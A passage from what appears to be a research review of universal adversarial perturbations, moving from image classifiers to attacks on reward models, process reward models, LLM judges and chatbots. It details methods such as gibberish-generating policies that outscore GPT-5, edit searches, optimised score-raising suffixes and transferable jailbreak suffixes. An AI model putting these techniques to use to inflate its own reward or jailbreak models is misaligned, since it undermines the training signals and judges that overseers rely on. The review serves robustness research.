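Perturbations transfer best within two pairs of networks. They transfer between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which differ mainly in depth, with almost no loss, and between VGG-F and CaffeNet at 72% to 74%. GoogLeNet's perturbation transfers worst, averaging 43% on the other networks. Transfer isn't symmetric, since VGG-19's perturbation fools VGG-F on 64.0% of images and VGG-F's fools VGG-19 on 42.1%. The table has no row for random noise under the same limit, so we can't easily tell how much of a 39% fooling rate reflects a shared weakness.

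In these experiments, a perturbation's success on its original network is a poor predictor of how well it transfers. The VGG-F and CaffeNet perturbations are the strongest on their own networks but fool the other networks on only about 50% of images on average, while the two weakest, from VGG-16 and VGG-19, average more than 60%. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) says that a higher rate on the source network generally goes with better transfer, but its own figures for perturbations made on VGG-19 fit this poorly. The 2016 perturbation fools VGG-19 on 77.8% of images and ResNet-152 on 58.0%, while a later one, T-UAP, reaches 94.0% on VGG-19 but only 36.4% on ResNet-152. This may be because a stronger search exploits more features specific to the source network.

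### The geometric explanation

If the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore looked for structure that the boundaries share. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changes the image's predicted class. This perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. They scaled these vectors to equal length and made them the columns of a matrix.

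The singular values of such a matrix show how strongly the vectors concentrate along a few directions. A linear classifier with two classes has one flat boundary, so all the vectors lie along a single line and only one singular value is nonzero. The singular values fall slowly for random vectors but fell quickly for CaffeNet, so a small part of the space contains most of the directions in which images are vulnerable. The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 leading directions. It fooled nearly 38% of new images, almost four times the rate for ordinary random noise but less than half the rate for the full algorithm.

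*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) addresses the remaining gap with a second theory. It proves that if boundaries are locally flat and their perpendiculars lie in $m$ shared directions, a universal perturbation exists whose size grows with $\sqrt{m}$. But in deep networks $m$ is usually larger than the number of classes, and the guaranteed size is too large to explain the tiny perturbations the algorithm finds.

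Curvature gives a tighter bound. Suppose the boundary curves around most images along the same $m$ directions, with curvature of at least $\kappa$. Measured in multiples of the distance from an image to its nearest boundary, the size of perturbation that suffices is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a small curvature of 0.01, this is about 35, compared with about 165 under the flat theory. The paper reports that real networks have these shared curved directions.

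This explanation fits the finding that a few hundred images are enough, because the images only have to reveal the shared directions. It doesn't identify what in the training data creates those directions, and it predicts transfer only if separately trained networks have the same directions. The 2017 paper presents its framework as explaining transfer too, but its theorems concern one classifier at a time.

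### The feature explanation

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace the weakness to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if that number correlates with the correct class. A feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst small perturbation. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including non-robust ones that people cannot see. An adversarial perturbation works by reversing the non-robust ones.

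To test this, they built a training set in which every label looks wrong. They took an image, chose a different class at random, added a small perturbation that made an existing network assign that class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture of a dog could still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

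In a harder version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify ordinary photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, rebuilding each training image to keep only the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that resisted perturbations fairly well. If the feature explanation is right, changing the data can remove the weakness, and networks trained on similar data will share it. They found support for the second prediction by training five types of network on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also the ones ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most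 often.

They concede that there are other kinds of adversarial example, including some that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides the fragile features into small patterns entangled with robust features and patterns that are artefacts of the dataset.

All of these experiments used perturbations tailored to single images. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the mislabelling test with universal perturbations and ten classes, so chance accuracy was 10%. Networks that learned from tailored perturbations reached 74.5% accuracy, while those that learned from universal ones reached 23.2%. The universal perturbations also transferred much less well to other networks. In a further test, accuracy was 57.4% when each perturbation had to work on eight images,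 34.3% with 16 and 21.8% with 32.

The universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than the tailored ones. When magnified, they show recognisable bird heads or outlines of cars, and the patches that look most like the target class fool the network most often. Universal perturbations also keep some of their effect when shifted sideways, whereas tailored ones do no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels.

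Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) suggest why in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared a network's outputs for a photograph, for a universal perturbation and for the two added together. The combined outputs closely resembled those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the photograph. A perturbation tailored to one image does not dominate in this way, because it works only in combination with that image. A universal perturbation seems to contain a few patterns strong enough to override almost any picture. These patterns would be only a small part of what the network has learned.

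The geometric and feature explanations are compatible, since those strong patterns could be the shared directions. The geometric explanation better accounts for why one perturbation works on many images, while the feature explanation better accounts for why different networks share weaknesses. However, Park and colleagues' results suggest that the feature explanation is considerably weaker for universal perturbations than for tailored ones.

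### Perturbations made without the training data

If images act mainly as background noise, an attacker shouldn't need the original training set. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by computing universal perturbations from COCO, an unrelated photo collection. According to their later survey, these perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 92.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 94.3% when the same method used ImageNet data. The drop was larger on ResNet-152, from 90.1% to 79.9%.

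Other methods use no photographs. An early one, Fast Feature Fool, searches for a perturbation that increases activity in every layer of the network, and it fooled VGG-16 on 47.1% of images. Another uses the network to synthesise a generic picture of each class, then attacks those pictures, and reached 71.6%. A version with artificial jigsaw patterns reached 89.5%.

All these methods need the network's weights but not its training data, so keeping the data secret does little to protect a published model. The same may apply to a reward model whose developer releases the weights but not the preference pairs.

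### Universal adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train the network on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added them to half of its training images and continued training. When they computed a new perturbation against the retrained network, the fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, it was 80.0%. The network had mostly learned to resist the ten perturbations used in training, so an attacker could still find a new one that worked.

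Shafahi and colleagues instead let the perturbation change throughout training. With $w$ for the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one image, they solve

$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(w,\, x_i+\delta)$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is its size limit. The inner maximisation finds the single perturbation that does the most damage across all images, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to withstand it. The algorithm keeps one perturbation throughout training and alternates between a step that improves the network and a step that strengthens the perturbation, because solving the inner problem from scratch after every update would be far too slow. This doubles the amount of computation in training. A more efficient variant calculates both updates from the same gradient computation and adds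 almost no extra work.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a new universal attack against each trained network:

| Training method | Under universal attack | On clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Tailored perturbations, one gradient step each | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| Tailored perturbations, seven gradient steps each | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| Universal | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| Universal, cheaper variant | 86.1% | 93.5% |

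Universal training outperformed the seven-step method with about a quarter of the computation. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy on clean images by more. An ordinary AlexNet, an older type of network, scored 56.4% on clean images and 3.9% under attack. After universal training, it scored 49.5% on clean images and 42.0% under attack. The variant that uses less computation scored only 28.3% under attack.

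The protection is also narrow. A CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations resisted them almost completely, but it classified only 17.2% of images correctly when the attacker tailored a perturbation to each one. Such training makes sense against an attacker who has to prepare one perturbation in advance, but it is far from enough against one who can adapt to each input.

### Vision-language models

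Recent work has moved from this earlier generation of networks to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests universal patches on four models and three datasets. The patches steer the models' replies to a fixed sentence such as "I am sorry". A patch made on one model worked well on the three others. Transfer between datasets was weaker, probably because the datasets contain different kinds of images. A perturbation that is universal on one set of inputs may therefore be much less so on another.

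Other papers are more cautious about transfer. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes transfer as limited in some settings, particularly when the perturbation has to be small. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) claims that nobody had tested universal attacks on driving systems built on vision-language models. Transfer would matter there because someone who sticks a patch on a road sign may not know which model an approaching car uses.

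Free-text output also makes an attack's success harder to define. *VisInject* (2026) scores disruption and injection separately because a perturbation can disrupt a model's answer without inserting the attacker's content. Its released data contain 6,615 response pairs produced with 21 universal images.

### What carries over to reward models

The models in this literature most similar to reward models are image-quality metrics, networks that predict how people would rate a picture. Software developers use them to compare and tune video compression, much as an RL run uses a reward model. In *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022) trained one perturbation for each of seven metrics, using 10,000 images, to raise that metric's score.

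On the metric PaQ-2-PiQ, a single perturbation with an amplitude of 10% of the pixel range raised the scores of 200 new images by 42.3 points on average. An attack tailored to each image raised them by 56.8. Across all the amplitudes tested, the universal attack achieved 70% of the tailored attack's gain in 0.1% of the time. Shumitskaya and colleagues classed four of the seven metrics as vulnerable. Agreement with people on ordinary images didn't guarantee resistance to attack, since one of the four, MDTVSFA, had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.94) among the six metrics for which they report one.

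A score can rise without crossing any boundary, which makes a universal attack easier in one respect. Suppose a scorer is linear, so that $r(x) = w\cdot x$. Adding $v$ changes every score by the same amount:

$$r(x+v)-r(x) = w\cdot v$$

One well-chosen perturbation therefore raises the score of every input, but in a linear classifier with two balanced classes, it can change the predicted class only for the half of the inputs on one side of the boundary. For a nonlinear scorer, a small perturbation raises the score of most inputs if their gradients point in roughly the same direction. One attack in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) relies on this by averaging the best single step for each of many images.

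But in the linear case the perturbation only adds the same bonus to every score, which leaves the safe-unsafe gap unchanged. The averages for PaQ-2-PiQ don't show whether bad pictures gained more than good ones, which is what would matter for RL.

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that an attacker could maximise the average loss by making the loss on one image enormous, so they capped each image's contribution. An attack on a reward model could likewise raise the average score by greatly inflating the scores of a few responses. To support a claim of universality, a study therefore needs to report the share of new prompts on which the attack raises the score, and compare it with the share for random text of the same length.

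Universal perturbations are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can change an image by a tiny amount in any direction and scale the change up or down, but a token is either present or absent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prefixes. Researchers have found universal perturbations to the numerical vectors that represent words inside text classifiers, but a policy outputs only tokens, so it cannot produce a vector that matches no token. Universal phrases made of real tokens also exist, and they are the relevant precedent for reward models.

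There is also no agreed measure of a small change to a text. A change of ten brightness levels out of 255 is hard to see anywhere in a picture, but inserting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while adding a long polite opening may leave its meaning intact. In RL fine-tuning, the KL penalty partly replaces the limit on perturbation size, but it restricts the policy's average behaviour and doesn't forbid any particular response.

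The lack of a measure also affects defences. Universal adversarial training works against a defined set of perturbations, and it can strengthen its perturbation with a single gradient step, which takes little compute. Adapting it to text requires choosing which insertions to defend against, by length, position or plausibility, and running a discrete search for the worst of them as the scorer changes. A scorer trained against ten-token prefixes could still overrate a longer prefix or a different kind of edit.

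## Attack experiments on reward models that output a score

A reward model gives any text a score, so an attacker can keep changing the text and checking whether the score rises. Three recent studies do this in different ways. In Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues train a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores too highly. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a language model to produce text that isn't in any language. Tamber and colleagues edit rejected answers until they outscore the chosen ones.

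| Study | What the search produces | What the search needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | A policy that writes a new answer to each prompt | Scores from the target and from a second reward model | The target prefers the answer, and a trusted judge prefers the alternative |
| Zhang and colleagues | A policy that produces gibberish for each prompt | Scores from the target | The gibberish outscores GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
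| Tamber and colleagues | An edited version of one rejected answer | Scores from the target, and gradients for one kind of edit | The edited answer outscores the chosen one |

In all three designs, the adversarial text can change from prompt to prompt. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that one fixed prefix would work.

### Adv-RM: high on one reward model, low on another

An automated search for overrated answers needs some way to tell that an answer is bad, because a high score could also mean that the answer is good. Adv-RM uses a second reward model for this. Let $R_1$ be the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the target's average score for the starting model's ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The attacking policy earns

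$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Bukharin and colleagues tried weights $\lambda$ of 8, 10 and 12. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both gets −27. Once an answer is above the threshold, losing a point on the second model counts ten times as much as gaining a point on the target. The search therefore favours terrible answers that the target rates above average, and doesn't measure how high a bad answer can score.

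Disagreement between two reward models is a good sign of a bad answer only when the disagreement is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among answers from the attacking policy but almost zero (−0.05) among ordinary answers.

The researchers first tested the attack on 8-billion-parameter reward models and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 prompts, and the researchers kept the one with the largest disagreement. Adv-RM succeeded on every test prompt, even under the strict criterion, which requires a very low gold score. On the training prompts, its strict success rate was 93%. That rate fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight and to zero without the threshold.

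The baseline closest to normal RL was a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was best for quality. It succeeded on 7.6% of test prompts under the basic criterion and 1.3% under the strict one. Many of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The serious failures existed, but a policy trained only to raise the target's score rarely reached them in that time.

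### Three leading reward models and their different flaws

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Four annotators, who didn't know which method produced each answer, compared 50 pairs per method. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge disagreed with the target in the way the attack was designed to cause.

| Target | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | TextFooler, human judges | Overtrained policy, human judges |
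|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 13% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% | 18% |

Each target had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model rewarded long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model rewarded answers without punctuation.

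A policy can exploit these flaws on almost any prompt by following a general rule, so they are closer to universal than edits tailored to one answer. But a policy that repeats each prompt writes a different text every time. An answer can leave out punctuation whether its content is safe or unsafe. The experiment used general helpfulness prompts and didn't measure whether missing punctuation raises the scores of unsafe answers more than those of safe ones.

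Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B Nemotron model, while human judges confirmed 83%. Using Llama 405B in their place would have hidden most of that model's failures. LLM judges can also overcount successful attacks. DeepSeek R1 counted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model as successes, nearly three times the share that human judges did.

Bukharin and colleagues also scored the attacks on the other reward models. They report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This result comes partly from the design of the experiment. When they attacked Skywork and the 340B Nemotron, they used the 70B Nemotron as the second reward model and rewarded the policy for answers it scored low, so those answers could hardly transfer to it. The result is therefore only limited evidence that an attacker without access to a laboratory's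 reward model might get little help from public ones.

The lack of transfer in the opposite direction, from the 70B model to the 340B, is more informative because that attack used an in-house NVIDIA reward model as its second scorer. However, the in-house model may share training data or scoring tendencies with the 340B. In general, Adv-RM selects against errors that reward models have in common. The researchers acknowledge that it can miss a bad answer that every model overrates, which is the kind that would transfer.

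### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM starts from a chat model, so it mostly explores text that resembles chat. Zhang and colleagues wanted to search further away. Their method, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), puts a fixed lookup table between the policy and the reward model:

1. The policy writes a response to the prompt as usual.
2. A program replaces each token with the one assigned to it in the table, which turns the response into gibberish.
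3. The reward model scores the gibberish as an answer to the original prompt.
4. RL treats that score as the reward for the policy's original tokens.

The table stays fixed during training. From the start, it turns the policy's fluent sentences into nonsense before they reach the reward model. This gives RL gibberish to reinforce, which a chat model would almost never sample on its own. The attack needs no gradients and no second reward model.

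Zhang and colleagues built the table in two ways. In one, a Qwen model wrote the tokens and the program looked up their IDs in the Llama vocabulary, where the same IDs stand for different tokens. In the other, a Llama model wrote the tokens and the program shuffled the vocabulary. They trained each policy on 10,000 real user prompts and tested it on 100 others, with eight responses to each. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2.

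| Text scored by the Llama reward model | Mean score | Share above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| 2,048 random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Gibberish from the mismatched vocabularies | 33.6 | 97.6% |
| Gibberish from the shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% |

If we read the scores as Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between 43.8 and 17.5 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

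The random-token row shows that the reward model doesn't overrate all gibberish. Before training, responses passed through the shuffled vocabulary averaged −18.2 and beat GPT-5 only 1.1% of the time, so the later success came from the search. This also limits what we can learn from random samples about a reward model's highest scores. The evidence that open reward models have light-tailed scores came partly from random token sequences. On the Skywork model, the best of eight random sequences scored −2.3 on average, about 46 points below what a trained policy reached.

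The attack also worked on the Qwen version of the reward model, though by smaller margins. GPT-5's answers scored 8.1 on average and random tokens scored −7.9. Gibberish from the mismatched vocabularies averaged 16.9 and beat GPT-5 on 97.9% of responses, while gibberish from the shuffled vocabulary averaged 14.8 and beat it on 92.9%. Both model families are therefore vulnerable to this kind of search. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each target and report no transfer test, so it is unknown whether the same text would work on both.

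They also don't report testing one gibberish response on other prompts. That test would be easy, and we have some reason to expect the response to keep scoring high. For the shuffled vocabulary, the lowest of the eight scores per prompt averaged 42.8 and the highest averaged 44.5, so the policy had settled on text that scores about equally well every time. It may have learned one pattern that suits every prompt, or how to adapt the pattern to each one.

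A short piece of this gibberish would probably not get a high score. The researchers cut off responses from the mismatched-vocabulary attack at every 256 tokens and scored the text before each cut. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and the mean score at every length up to 1,792 tokens was below that of GPT-5's answers. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the mean jumped from about 7 to more than 30. The maximum length in training was also 2,048 tokens, and the policy was rewarded only for its finished response, so training didn't push it to make the earlier pieces score well. A search for short texts might find some that work, but these results aren't evidence of a powerful ten-token prefix.

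The attack also differs greatly from ordinary RL fine-tuning, which has no lookup table and usually has a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. As a rough illustration, suppose a normal policy learned to write 2,048 tokens of high-scoring gibberish, and the reference model gave each token a probability of one in ten on average. That is a high probability for gibberish, although repetition would make some of it predictable. The divergence would be about 4,700 nats, so a gain of 26 points would outweigh the penalty only if $\beta$ were below about 0.006. The experiment therefore shows how badly a top-ranked reward model can fail, but it provides much less evidence about what a policy would learn under a normal penalty. The gibberish also contains no harmful content for RL to reinforce.

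### Editing a rejected answer until it wins

Tamber and colleagues started with real answers to 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected answers. They kept only prompts on which every model they compared had ranked the chosen answer first, so each successful attack reverses a correct judgement.

The search makes small changes to a rejected answer, keeps the 16 most promising versions and changes those again, for up to 512 steps. The experiments tested simple edits to characters and words, the gradient-guided HotFlip attack, and a method that uses a separate language model to suggest words that fit the context. All of these except HotFlip need only the target reward model's scores.

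The table gives attack success rates for the paper's own 3-billion-parameter reward model, which had no adversarial training, and for three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. The last column shows results for the separate test with an unrelated sentence in the chosen answer, where any rise in score counts as a success.

| Reward model | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip | Words that fit the context | Unrelated sentence |
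|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended 3B model | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.0% |

Access to gradients made little difference. The method that used plausible words was the most successful on all four models. On the undefended model it was also the fastest, averaging 49 steps, though this still meant scoring about 12,000 texts per answer. The other two methods averaged nearly 100 steps. These averages count each failure as 512 steps.

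The Skywork models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, resisted the edits better than the undefended model. Size didn't help consistently, since the 3B version was more robust than both the 1B and the 8B, which is the version TOMPA attacked.

High success rates after dozens of edits are hard to interpret, because Tamber and colleagues don't check whether the edited answer is still bad. Replacing 50 words with others that fit the context can change what an answer means. In their parallel tests on search models, they edited a passage about trees until a ranking model placed it first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. By then the passage had sentences about coffee and coffee poisoning in it, which made it more relevant to the question. A reward model that raises its score for an edited answer may likewise be responding to a real improvement.

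The search also tailors these edits to one answer at a time, so it can exploit any accidental weakness in that text. The result gives no evidence that the same replacements would work on another answer.

### Why a random sentence rarely helps

The 2.3% figure comes from a much larger number of trials. For each chosen answer, Tamber and colleagues made 100 versions by placing a sentence at the start, middle or end, and another 100 by asking a language model to blend a sentence in. The sentences came from Wikipedia and web passages. Search models did far worse on a similar test, with scores rising in 31% of trials for one type and 21% for another. Reward models apparently learn to penalize irrelevant material, at least when it is ordinary prose in a good answer.

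The 2.3% and 99.3% figures are not directly comparable. The sentences were random and were added to good answers, whereas the edits came from a long search and were made to bad answers. The sentences also had a much easier criterion to meet.

The average is also weak evidence about whether a universal sentence exists, because each trial drew a different sentence at random. If one sentence in a thousand raised the score on every prompt, it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the average. An attacker needs only that one sentence, so each sentence's success rate across many prompts would be more useful, but the study doesn't report it. The test does show that an attacker can't expect to find such a sentence by picking a few at random.

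One of the paper's worked examples comes closer to a successful prefix. The prompt asked for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, and the chosen answer was a refusal. The refusal's score rose when the researchers put a line announcing a successful jailbreak in front of it. This is a real error by the reward model, but it raised the score of a safe answer.

### One fixed text against scorers of reasoning

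The experiment that comes closest to testing a universal text used process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, looked for a single sequence of tokens $e$ that raises the average score of a batch $B$ of flawed mathematical solutions:

$$\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q,\tau\oplus e)\;-\;\lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

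Here $q$ is the question, $\tau$ the flawed solution and $\tau\oplus e$ the solution with the extra text added. The search begins with blends of many tokens, because gradients can adjust a blend smoothly. The term $\Omega$ measures how mixed the blends are, and raising its weight $\lambda$ during the search forces each blend towards a single real token. The researchers optimised the text on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested it on flawed solutions to problems from 2025.

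On a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, whose scores estimate the probability of success, a single 100-token suffix raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on problems not used in the search. A 50-token suffix raised the average by 0.224. The suffixes consisted mostly of formatting marks and the connecting words of mathematical prose.

The same method largely failed on two larger models. It raised the score by 0.070 on a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, but on a Qwen model of the same size, the score fell by 0.042 on the new problems. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to the way they combined its step scores. They took the lowest score of any step, whereas for Skywork they took the score of the last step, which is next to the suffix. The Qwen model is designed to find the first error, so the added text had to go before the solution and raise the score of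 the worst step that followed.

The attack on Qwen may have failed as much because the search was weak as because the model is strong. Adding 100 optimised tokens lowered the average score from 0.658 to 0.437, even on the problems used for the optimisation. An optimiser that could find filler that doesn't lower the score would presumably have stayed near 0.658, so this failure is poor evidence that no effective text exists.

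In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for much shorter strings, of up to seven tokens, that made a small Llama judge accept wrong answers. They then tried these strings on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter reward model that gives scores from 1 to 5. On 100 prompts with rejected responses, LMUnit gave 4 or more in 37.7% of cases without the strings and 80.9% with them, and one four-token string succeeded every time.

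This is a striking result for fixed text, but the paper's standard test replaces the whole answer with the string. A reward model that overrates a near-empty answer may not overrate a bad answer with the same string attached. In tests on LLM judges, Li and colleagues found much lower success rates when they added the string to a wrong answer instead of replacing the answer.

### Attacks on unsafe answers

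Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for answers that reward models overrate, using two safety preference datasets, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails. They first trained a policy on reversed preferences so that it would tend to write the kind of answer people reject. At each position, the search took this policy's most likely next tokens and picked the one with the best combination of reward and probability. An attack succeeded if the finished answer outscored the preferred one.

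In this experiment, unlike the editing experiments, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the content of each answer still belonged to the rejected class. The search found answers that remained bad and scored too high. But simpler methods, such as random changes and prompts that asked for particular attributes, worked about as well on rejected answers.

The reward models in this experiment were also weak. They ranked only 63% of ordinary test pairs correctly on the Anthropic data and 69% on BeaverTails, so the wrong answer already scored higher in about a third of pairs without any attack. The result confirms that harmful answers can score above harmless ones, but it doesn't show how much an attack would add against a leading reward model. Since the search generates a new answer for each prompt, it also doesn't identify text that can be reused across prompts.

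For the slur-generator prompt, Tamber and colleagues took a rejected eight-step guide, left the first five steps intact and edited the rest until the guide outscored the refusal. HotFlip needed 371 token replacements, and a method that chose words to fit the context needed 195. HotFlip made the later steps incoherent, while the other method introduced advice to make the generator almost useless and a statement that producing racist content is illegal. The edited guide still contained harmful instructions and should not have outscored a refusal, but some of its higher score may have come from text that made it less harmful.

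The experiment most relevant to the question would place one fixed prefix before intact unsafe answers to many prompts and measure the change in a scalar reward model's scores. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment. Li and colleagues explicitly restrict their work to correctness and don't attempt to produce harmful content. Tiwari and colleagues' method could be adapted with little change by replacing the flawed solutions in the batch with unsafe answers and putting the optimised text at the start. The test would also need safe answers to the same prompts for comparison.

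## Transfer experiments: inputs found on one language model and tried on others

Most transfer experiments with text have used chatbots or LLM judges, so their results apply to reward models only indirectly.

### Suffixes that make chatbots comply

In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used gradients to search for short token sequences that push a text model, such as a classifier, towards a chosen prediction. They called these sequences universal triggers, although they work without any tampering with the training data. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues adapted the search to find suffixes that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. They optimised the suffixes on small open chatbots and reported that these also worked on other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

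Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this claim on 13 open chatbots. Six of them, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been safety-trained by preference optimisation (RLHF or DPO), and the other seven had not. They optimised three suffixes on each of three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used. They then measured how many percentage points each suffix added to the share of 25 harmful requests that a chatbot answered harmfully, using Llama Guard to classify the answers.

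The average increase was close to zero on all six preference-optimised models. Transfer to the other models was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three combinations had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only on Vicuna models also worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B. Two other search methods gave equally inconsistent results.

Using Zou and colleagues' set-up, Meade and colleagues got similar success rates on the four open models that both studies tested. They found no transfer to Llama2-7B-Chat, for which the earlier paper reported no result. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The earlier claim seems to have been too broad because it relied on models that were easy to attack.

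Some of the failures are weak evidence about transfer because the search had already failed on the source model. Suffixes optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat added only 4 points on that model, and two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 chatbots together produced no harmful answers from either. Suffixes that worked on their source models provide better evidence. The researchers tried 21 combinations of source models, and even the best had almost no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat or one of the Starling chatbots, while Koala-7B was highly vulnerable.

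Preference optimisation doesn't guarantee this resistance. Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, and found the two versions about equally easy to attack. They suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work well.

Transfer across prompts also varies greatly by model. On models with only supervised fine-tuning, suffixes optimised on 25 requests generally worked on new ones, including requests for hate speech, which the search had not covered. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports tests of suffixes each made for a single request. On Mistral-7B, suffixes made for cybercrime requests succeeded on 100% of misinformation requests but only 48% of other cybercrime requests. On Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, fewer than 1% of attempts on new prompts succeeded.

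*AnchorRep* attributes universality to insufficient safety training. Vicuna-7B does not fit that explanation well, since Meade and colleagues found it easy to attack. Their suffixes probably generalised better on Vicuna because the search optimised them for 25 requests at once. The most universal suffix in the Mistral test worked on 93.1% of prompts, even though the search had optimised it poorly for the request used to find it. The paper suggests that longer optimisation fits a suffix to the details of one prompt.

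The near-zero results for well-trained chatbots shouldn't reassure anyone about reward models, which score every text and have no refusal to overcome.

### A four-word phrase that raises judges' scores

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, ran an experiment closer to an attack on a reward model. They looked for a phrase that would raise an LLM judge's score for any text it was added to. They searched on a surrogate model, FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters. They tried every word in an English word list at the end of 40 machine-written summaries, kept the word that gave the highest average score, and repeated this step until the phrase had four words. The search needed scores but no gradients.

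The 40 summaries came from 20 news articles, with two per article. Raina and colleagues tested the phrase on 80 other articles, each with 16 summaries. On the surrogate, the phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5. They also added the phrase to one summary at a time and recorded where that summary ranked among the 16. Its average rank was 1.03, compared with the 8.5 expected if the phrase had no effect.

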